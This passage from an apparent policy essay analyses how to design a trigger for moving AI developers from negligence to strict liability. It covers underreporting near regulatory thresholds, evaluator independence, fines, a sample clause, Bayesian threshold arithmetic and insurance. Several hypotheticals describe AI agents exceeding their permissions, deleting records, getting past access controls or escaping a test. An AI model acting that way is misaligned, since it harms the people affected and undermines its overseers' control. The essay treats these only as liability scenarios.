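When a trigger counts incidents across the whole industry, a developer often can't tell whether its own report will matter. If its rivals will report enough incidents to meet the threshold anyway, hiding one more achieves nothing and risks a fine. Each developer may therefore rely on others to hide incidents, but may also rely on them to do the expensive safety work. Developers also share an interest in underreporting, and could work together to persuade officials to define incidents narrowly. A careful developer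 may still become strictly liable because of a careless one.

### What companies do near a threshold

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a cluster of companies with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They concluded that companies were staying small to avoid the rules, and estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

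In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recounted employees using payroll records, and the cluster of companies at 49 employees disappeared. Many companies had apparently grown past the threshold but reported a smaller number. The share that underreported their workforce rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on. Garicano and colleagues say their results hold when they allow for evasion, so some companies may really have stayed small.

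Companies seem to have avoided setting up works councils by underreporting their number of employees. The share with a council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the reported number passed 49. The number on the tax return was often the only one a union could see, and falsifying it brought no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll records could bring heavy fines. Legislators choosing a trigger for strict AI liability should prefer a number that companies already file for another purpose and would find costly to falsify.

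Workplace injuries are more like AI incidents, because the company usually learns of them before the government does. Since 2015, American employers have had to report amputations and other severe injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance* (2018) cites estimates that employers fail to report half or more of these injuries. Massachusetts officials checked workers' compensation claims for the most serious amputations and found that employers had reported only 38 of 120.

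Some employers didn't know about the rule, and others expected to pay little for ignoring it. OSHA had raised the basic penalty for an unreported severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000, but staff didn't always impose it. The auditors found that 17 of the 21 late reports they examined should have led to a penalty. Employers must also file yearly injury summaries for many workplaces, but GAO estimated that they did so for only 35 percent of those workplaces for 2016 and 46 percent for 2018.

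Large companies with compliance departments can also fail to report harm. American law requires carmakers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regular reports of deaths and injuries, so that it can spot defects early. Honda reported 1,114 claims and left out 1,729 over the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014, Honda blamed missing dates in a database, coding problems and its narrow reading of the rule on which notices counted. A count that depended on Honda's reports would have missed three-fifths of the claims, though the omissions don't prove deliberate concealment.

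From 1999, OSHA chose workplaces for inspection if their injury rates exceeded a cutoff. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied 154,808 pairs of reports filed four years apart. The chance of a planned inspection jumped by 22.7 percentage points at the cutoff, but employers' reported rates did not cluster just below it, probably because employers reported their injuries before OSHA set the cutoff.

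Hiding the threshold doesn't guarantee honest reports, since an employer can still leave out injuries to be safe. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns employers in *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* not to record injuries needlessly, because doing so raises the rate OSHA uses to choose inspection targets. That advice is lawful, but it encourages employers to leave out borderline cases. A secret threshold would also work badly for AI liability, because developers and insurers need to know in advance what would change the rule.

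AI developers would have a stronger motive to underreport than these companies did, because a switch to strict liability could cost them far more than a works council or an inspection costs a factory. Officials could watch a few frontier developers more easily than OSHA watches millions of workplaces. But most traces of a model escaping a test may be on the developer's own servers, whereas an amputation leaves hospital and insurance records. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days late, and only because OpenAI reported it.

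### Who should do the testing?

If an outside body tests every model above a compute threshold, a developer can't avoid damaging evidence by choosing not to test. But Ramakrishnan doubts that today's evaluators are independent enough. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of them, and some may still own shares in those companies. The evaluators also need the companies' permission to test their models, so they could lose access if they publish a harsh report. Even after Anthropic gave METR access, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

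A law could have a government agency choose the evaluator, pay it from a fee on all developers and guarantee its access. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this would help. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit.

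But AI evaluators have to guess which abilities to test for, while pollution auditors measure known substances. AI evaluators also see little of what a model does after release, so a trigger based on incidents would still depend heavily on the developer's reports.

### How large must a fine be?

Suppose hiding a report would delay strict liability for a year and save a developer $90 million, and officials have a 30 percent chance of finding out. A fine would have to reach $300 million to make concealment unprofitable. If the law also applied strict liability from the day the report was due, a developer that was caught would save nothing, and a fine of $210 million would be enough.

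Existing penalties are far smaller. California's frontier AI law allows up to $1 million per violation. Congress had capped Honda's fine at $35 million for each of two series of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, so Honda paid about $20,000 for each death or injury claim it had failed to report. The administration wanted to raise the cap to $300 million.

Fines for false reports don't penalize a developer that never looked for harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that injures someone should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable if it had not hired independent investigators. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they apply only after a victim has won a lawsuit, which a developer can prevent by successfully concealing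 the harm. Ramakrishnan also suggests that the government require developers to investigate.

### Protecting the people who report

In aviation, limits on how reports can be used encourage people to file them. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA can't use these reports to punish them unless the reports involve an accident or a crime. A separate law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can use the facts its investigators collect.

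An AI law that kept incident reports out of court would deal with the problem Ramakrishnan describes, because developers would have less to fear from writing them. But a trigger would still give developers a reason to hide incidents, because a report can count toward the threshold for strict liability even if no jury sees it.

Confidentiality could also harm the people the law is meant to help. The hospital patient, for example, could no longer use the developer's earlier report of the same fault to prove carelessness. She wouldn't need the report under strict liability, so confidentiality would harm victims most while negligence still applied. A legislature could follow the aviation rule and protect the developer's analysis of what went wrong, but leave its logs, test results and emails available to victims. That would preserve most of her case, although her lawyers would have to find an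 expert who could interpret the logs.

Haykel discusses a stronger inducement, giving developers immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. This would remove developers' reason to stay silent while the immunity lasted, but people injured in that period would need another source of compensation.

Lawsuits also produce evidence. In several suits over suicides and killings, plaintiffs have alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of safety checks on a chatbot into a week. Under strict liability, victims have less reason to look for such evidence, though Ramakrishnan notes that the prospect of punitive damages still gives them some. After a trigger is met, legislators may therefore learn less about how careful developers are, when they need that information to decide whether to relax the rule.

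Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but hasn't reported, though not the results of tests it never ran. When OSHA reviewed injury records between 2009 and 2012, it found violations in close to half of the workplaces it inspected. Workers' fear of reprisal was among the most important causes. California's AI law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but protection may not be enough for someone whose shares would lose value if the company became strictly liable. A reward could offset that loss. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee who had reported safety failures.

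### Treating silence as bad news

A law can also presume that a developer has met the threshold if the developer withholds the data needed to check. OSHA did something similar when it began considering employers for inspection if they had failed to file injury data. According to Safety News Alert's *Not reporting injuries could bring an OSHA inspector to your door*, the agency said this was "intended to discourage employers from not reporting" to avoid inspection.

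A presumption reverses the developer's incentive at little cost to the government. It works best when officials can tell that something is missing, such as a quarterly report or logs they have asked for. It doesn't help with incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. To find those, officials need a second source, as Massachusetts had in its compensation claims. For AI agents, that source could be insurers' records of losses.

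The presumption should apply only to the developer that withheld the data. If it applied to the whole industry, a developer about to leave the market could impose strict liability on all its rivals by refusing to file.

### Pressure on the officials who decide

Even when evidence is reported honestly, the official who receives it may prefer not to act, as Treasury's silence after the Boston bombing suggests. Developers know what escalation would cost them, and can pay lobbyists to argue for a high threshold before the law passes and a narrow reading afterward. Few future victims will lobby on the other side, because they don't yet know they will be injured. Nuclear utilities opposed a lower radiation threshold, and the regulator kept the old one.

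Officials who lack their own data are in a weak position to resist. Some OSHA staff told the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that they could rely only on what employers reported. An AI agency with its own testers could at least challenge a developer's account. Publishing the evidence would also help outsiders challenge the agency. Honda's settlement required it to let NHTSA publish two outside audits of its reporting, and to give up any claim that any part of them was privileged or confidential. An AI law could require the same for audits of incident reporting, while exempting test results that would help someone build a weapon.

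Some companies would lobby for escalation. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rules raised small firms' profits by about 7 percent if wages could adjust freely, because wages fell and the small firms were exempt. The wage effect may matter little in AI, but a small developer could still win customers if only its larger rivals became strictly liable. A rich developer might favor strict liability for everyone, especially with compulsory insurance that start-ups couldn't afford. Either could give officials evidence that nobody else has, including tests of a rival's model. The agency should accept such evidence but repeat the tests itself, since the supplier would profit from a false trigger.

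## What would a workable trigger clause contain?

The sample clause below is an illustration, not a recommendation. It combines a trigger with protections against delay and concealment. "The Department" means a government agency with its own testers.

1. **Coverage.** A developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations must submit its models to independent tests, report serious incidents within 15 days and carry insurance. The Department may add smaller developers.
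2. **Serious incidents.** An incident counts if an AI agent exceeds its permissions and someone dies or needs hospital treatment as a result, or if losses reach $5 million, adjusted for inflation. Losses include the cost of reasonable precautions. Injuries from one fault count as one incident. Victims may file reports too.
3. **Triggers.** Either of two facts can start escalation: three serious incidents within a year, or an independent evaluator's finding that a model can get past standard access controls despite its safeguards.
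4. **Decision.** The Department has 60 days to accept or reject the evidence. If it does neither, the stricter rule takes effect.
5. **Consequences.** After two incidents in a year, courts presume that the developer was at fault, until a year passes with fewer than two. After a trigger, developers are strictly liable, up to $15 billion per event, for harm their agents do by exceeding their permissions. This applies to agents they still supply 90 days later. An incident count affects all covered developers, and a finding affects only the model tested.
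6. **Catastrophes.** Strict liability applies from the first day to any event in which an agent exceeds its permissions and kills at least ten people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Such an event also counts as three incidents.
7. **Return.** Negligence applies again if there are no more than three incidents in two years and the Department finds that careful developers now keep the risk low.

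### Choosing the developers and the incidents

Compute determines only which developers the Department examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests another test, covering models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold would rise as models improved, so legislators would not have to keep updating it. But it would miss a specialized model with one dangerous skill and poor general scores, so the Department would still need the power to add developers.

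The clause covers developers instead of named models because, as Ball points out, companies update their models almost every week. An evaluator's finding should therefore apply to later versions of the same model, unless a new test shows the danger is gone.

Both the incidents that count toward the trigger and the harms that strict liability covers involve an agent exceeding its permissions. That excludes an investment adviser's bad stock tip but includes the hospital agent's deletion of a patient's only allergy record, because its permission to delete duplicates didn't cover that record.

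Victims can file reports because a developer may not know what its agent has done. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, as Porcaro recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026).

### Why three incidents?

Suppose legislators believe that agents cause either two serious incidents a year, which negligence can handle, or four, which would justify strict liability. Let *F* be the cost of a false trigger, *M* the cost of a missed one, and *p* the probability that the true rate is four. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and keeping negligence has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Escalating is cheaper when:

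*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed trigger is four times as bad as a false one, *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, and legislators should escalate once the probability passes 20 percent.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same condition for decisions such as whether to license a nuclear plant. Doctors use it to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that the condition fails if the same outcome enters the calculation twice. Here *M* must be the full loss from missing a rate that really is four. Legislators who reduce *M* because they doubt the rate is that high count their doubt twice and will escalate too late.

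Legislators also need a starting estimate. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that the rate is four, or odds of 0.43 (0.3/0.7). By the Poisson formula, a year with *k* incidents is 2ᵏ × e⁻² times as likely at a rate of four as at a rate of two. For three incidents, this ratio is 1.08. Multiplying it by 0.43 gives new odds of 0.46, or a probability of 32 percent.

| Incidents in the year | Probability that the rate is four | Expected cost of a trigger set at this number |
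|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 79% | 0.95 |

The probability is just under the 20 percent threshold after two incidents and well above it after three, so the trigger should be three incidents. The last column combines the expected costs of false and missed triggers. A trigger of two would cost only slightly more than a trigger of three, but a trigger of five would cost over 50 percent more.

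The right number of incidents depends on the ratio of *M* to *F*. If the two errors are equally harmful, legislators should escalate only above 50 percent. Four incidents fall just short of that, so the trigger should be five. If a missed trigger is five times as harmful, the threshold drops to 17 percent and two incidents are enough. Three is right only when *M* is between about 2.2 and 4.3 times *F*, and nobody can measure that ratio precisely.

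The starting estimate of 30 percent is already above the 20 percent line, so legislators who had to choose a permanent rule today should choose strict liability, at an expected cost of 0.70. Waiting makes sense only because a year's evidence may improve their choice. Suppose *F* and *M* are the costs of ten years under the wrong rule. A year of waiting under negligence then has an expected cost of 0.12, and the remaining nine years cost 0.46, for a total of 0.58. If the choice lasted only three years, and *F* and *M* covered that period instead, waiting would cost 0.74. That is more than 0.70, so legislators should adopt strict liability immediately.

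The trigger also needs regular revision. After a year with one incident, the probability falls to 10 percent. If new models bring a 10 percent chance each year that agents become more dangerous, the probability rises to 19 percent and the trigger stays at three. After a year with no incidents, the same calculation gives four. If people use agents twice as much, legislators should compare rates of four and eight, and the trigger becomes five. The Department could publish the new number each year using a formula in the statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends thresholds that officials can readily update.

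Kaplow also argues that when a rule works mainly by changing behavior, the amount of evidence required should depend on how much harmful activity the rule deters and how much useful activity it discourages, not on earlier estimates of how common the danger is. A trigger responds to existing agents but also affects which agents developers build next, so the 30 percent estimate becomes less useful once developers have adapted to the clause.

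The same method works for an evaluator's finding. Suppose three of 30 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it will flag 2.4 dangerous models and 2.7 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous. That is well above the 20 percent line, so escalation would be the better choice at these costs, even though more than half of the flagged models would be safe.

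### Why a 5 percent significance test is the wrong standard

Researchers often conclude that something has changed only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5 percent of the time. If the rate were still two incidents a year, 5.3 percent of years would have five or more, so this test would require six. A trigger of six has an expected loss of 0.95. Legislators would do better to adopt strict liability immediately, without any evidence, which has an expected loss of 0.70.

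In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) criticizes this use of significance tests in medicine. He points out that researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting one. The theory of testing does not justify those figures, and they do not reflect how much harm each mistake does.

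In an example from *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), wrongly adopting a new treatment shortens the average patient's life by two-thirds of a year, while wrongly rejecting it shortens it by four years. With a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting the treatment and a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the expected loss is 1/30 of a year if the old treatment is better and 4/5 of a year if the new one is. Swapping the error rates changes these losses to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the larger expected loss falls from almost ten months to less than two and a half.

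The American Statistical Association has also advised against basing policy only on whether a result passes such a threshold, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Statistics Organization Speaks Out on P Values*. But legislators can still use significance tests. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) cites an argument that researchers can choose the error rate to reflect the losses from each mistake. In those terms, the sample clause is a significance test that accepts a 32 percent chance of a false trigger in a year when the rate is two.

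### A middle step

With only two rules, the third incident would raise what a single responsible developer pays from $10 million to $100 million in the earlier example of $200 million of harm a year.

The sample clause adds a presumption of fault after the second incident. If that raised annual payments to $50 million, hiding the third incident would save $50 million a year instead of $90 million. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the fine needed to deter concealment would fall from $300 million to $167 million. The developer would also have a reason to hide the second incident, though a weaker one.

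A middle step also suits uncertain evidence. Suppose an unnecessary presumption causes a loss of 0.3, compared with 1 for unnecessary strict liability, and a needed presumption prevents half the loss from a missed trigger. The presumption is the best rule when the probability that the rate is four is between 13 and 26 percent. One incident leaves the probability below that range, two put it inside, and three put it above, which matches the steps in the clause.

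*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar scheme in medicine, with two thresholds for the probability that a patient is ill. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. Likewise, the Department could inspect the agents involved after a second incident instead of waiting for a third.

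### Who pays, and how much?

Nuclear law makes the plant's operator pay, but several companies may have contributed to an AI agent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers it close to infeasible to choose which of them should pay, because their roles are so hard to trace. The ARCH Act by Tsalidis avoids the choice by letting victims claim full compensation from any frontier developer involved, which can then seek contributions from the others. The act exempts companies that merely use the model, and a developer cannot shift its liability to them by contract.

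The sample clause could adopt these provisions, along with the act's rule that developers of models anyone can download are liable for foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of release. Without such a rule, a developer could escape strict liability by ending downloads before the 90 days were up.

The $15 billion cap applies only to strict liability. A victim who can prove carelessness may claim more, so the developer still has a reason to prevent disasters with damages above the cap. Trout would limit victims to the capped claim, which would keep premiums lower but remove that reason.

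The clause should require developers to carry insurance before any trigger is met, because the first serious accident may be the worst. Trout adds that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risk. Through premiums, they would pay something for that risk now, even if they don't believe in it.

Finding anyone to sell $15 billion of cover would be hard. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to help an AI insurance market develop. Until that market exists, the law could require cover in two layers. Each developer would buy a $500 million policy, and ten large developers would each promise to contribute up to $1.45 billion after a catastrophe. American nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents in a similar way.

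Developers that pay for one another's accidents have a reason to watch one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards and organize peer review of incidents. Trout describes how a nuclear industry body took its warnings to a utility's board after they went unheeded, which led to the firing of two top executives. However, a start-up with $200 million in assets couldn't credibly promise $1.45 billion, so the Department would have to set a smaller contribution for it or keep its model off the market.

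### When should negligence return?

If strict liability began and ended at the same level of evidence, the law could change back and forth every year. American securities rules avoid this problem by setting separate thresholds for entering and leaving a category. A company enters the top reporting category when outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares, and it leaves only when that figure falls below $560 million, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

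Changing a liability rule is expensive because developers must rewrite contracts and insurers must reprice policies. Suppose each change costs *S*. Escalation is worthwhile only when *p* is above (*F* + *S*) / (*F* + *M*), and a return to negligence is worthwhile only when *p* is below (*F* − *S*) / (*F* + *M*). If *S* is 0.5, these thresholds are 30 percent and 10 percent. Three incidents still justify escalation, since they bring *p* to 32 percent.

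If the probability starts at 32 percent, three incidents over the next two years would reduce it to 6 percent, and four would reduce it to 12 percent. The clause therefore allows a return only if there are three or fewer incidents in that period. The chance of meeting this condition is 43 percent if the true rate is two and 4 percent if it is four.

A low count isn't enough, because strict liability may have caused it by leading developers to withdraw risky agents that they would release again under negligence. So the Department must also find that careful developers can keep the risk low, as the Washington court did for aircraft. It would need evidence such as established safety standards and tests of agents that follow them. If the Department makes no finding, strict liability continues.

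### Three imagined histories

Suppose agents improve steadily and cause one, two, one, zero and one serious incidents over five years. Negligence applies throughout, but after the second incident in the second year, courts presume fault until the end of the third year. A patient injured during that period does not have to prove that the developer was careless, though the developer can still prove that it took care. Covered developers pay for tests, reports and insurance, but the law does little to discourage useful releases.

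Now suppose the first two years pass without a serious incident, and then an agent gets past a water utility's access controls. Forty people die, and the damage comes to $20 billion. Under the clause's ordinary trigger, this would be one incident, so the victims' families would have to prove negligence. But the separate rule for catastrophes makes the developer strictly liable, and its insurance pays $15 billion.

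The clause applies strict liability to catastrophes without waiting for evidence. It works much like the ARCH Act, with a cap, compulsory insurance and a sharp cutoff, though at ten deaths instead of 100. Because a catastrophe counts as three incidents, smaller accidents involving any covered developer's agents also fall under strict liability afterward, unless the Department rejects the evidence.

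In a third case, the true rate is two, but three incidents happen in the first year by chance. Based on the legislators' estimates, the probability of this kind of false alarm is 23 percent. The Department confirms the incidents, and strict liability begins 90 days later. One developer withdraws an agent that helps small clinics because its expected liability now exceeds its profit. Two incidents in the second year and one in the third allow the Department to restore negligence, but the clinics have gone without a useful tool for about two years.

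An error in a report would be easier to correct. If investigators found during the 90 days that a technician, not the agent, had deleted the files, the count would return to two and strict liability would not begin. If they discovered this later, the correction should apply only to future injuries, so that victims and insurers could rely on the rule in force when an injury occurred.

### The strongest objections

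Investors could fairly complain about uncertainty. By the legislators' estimates, there is a 45 percent chance of three or more incidents in the first year. Ignoring the middle step, developers in the $200 million example would expect to pay about $51 million a year on average after that, but would actually pay either $10 million or $100 million. Small public companies have complained to the SEC that they can't easily plan for compliance costs that depend on their share value on a single day.

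Liability policy is also uncertain without a trigger clause. Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that in October 2026 the Trump administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, members of its AI task force urged agencies to ease liability so that companies would disclose more, as Eastland reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). With a published clause, investors at least know what the stricter rule would be and what would bring it into force. This is more useful to large companies that can insure themselves than to a start-up that needs a fixed budget.

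The clause is also complicated, with two triggers, three levels of liability, a separate rule for catastrophes and different thresholds for entry and exit. The SEC describes its own system of company categories as "layered and complex" and has proposed replacing it with two main categories. Legislators who wanted a simpler clause could drop the presumption of fault, but liability would then change more sharply at the third incident. They should be more reluctant to drop the capability finding, because it is the only part that could trigger strict liability for ordinary accidents before anyone has been hurt.

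The most basic objection to a trigger clause is that strict liability should apply either now or never. Porcaro argues for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous now because developers can't fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. Opponents fear that strict liability would discourage a strategically important industry from developing, a concern that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises. They can add that a count of incidents measures only harm and leaves out the benefits that would be lost if the clause were triggered by mistake.

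The decision rule shows how far apart the two sides must be for evidence to make no difference. If *M* is four times *F*, someone who starts out more than 65 percent confident that the rate is four would escalate even after a year without incidents, so they have no reason to wait for the count. Someone who starts at 5 percent and considers the two errors equally bad would escalate only after at least eight incidents in a year, which would happen in only about one year in 20 even if the true rate were four.
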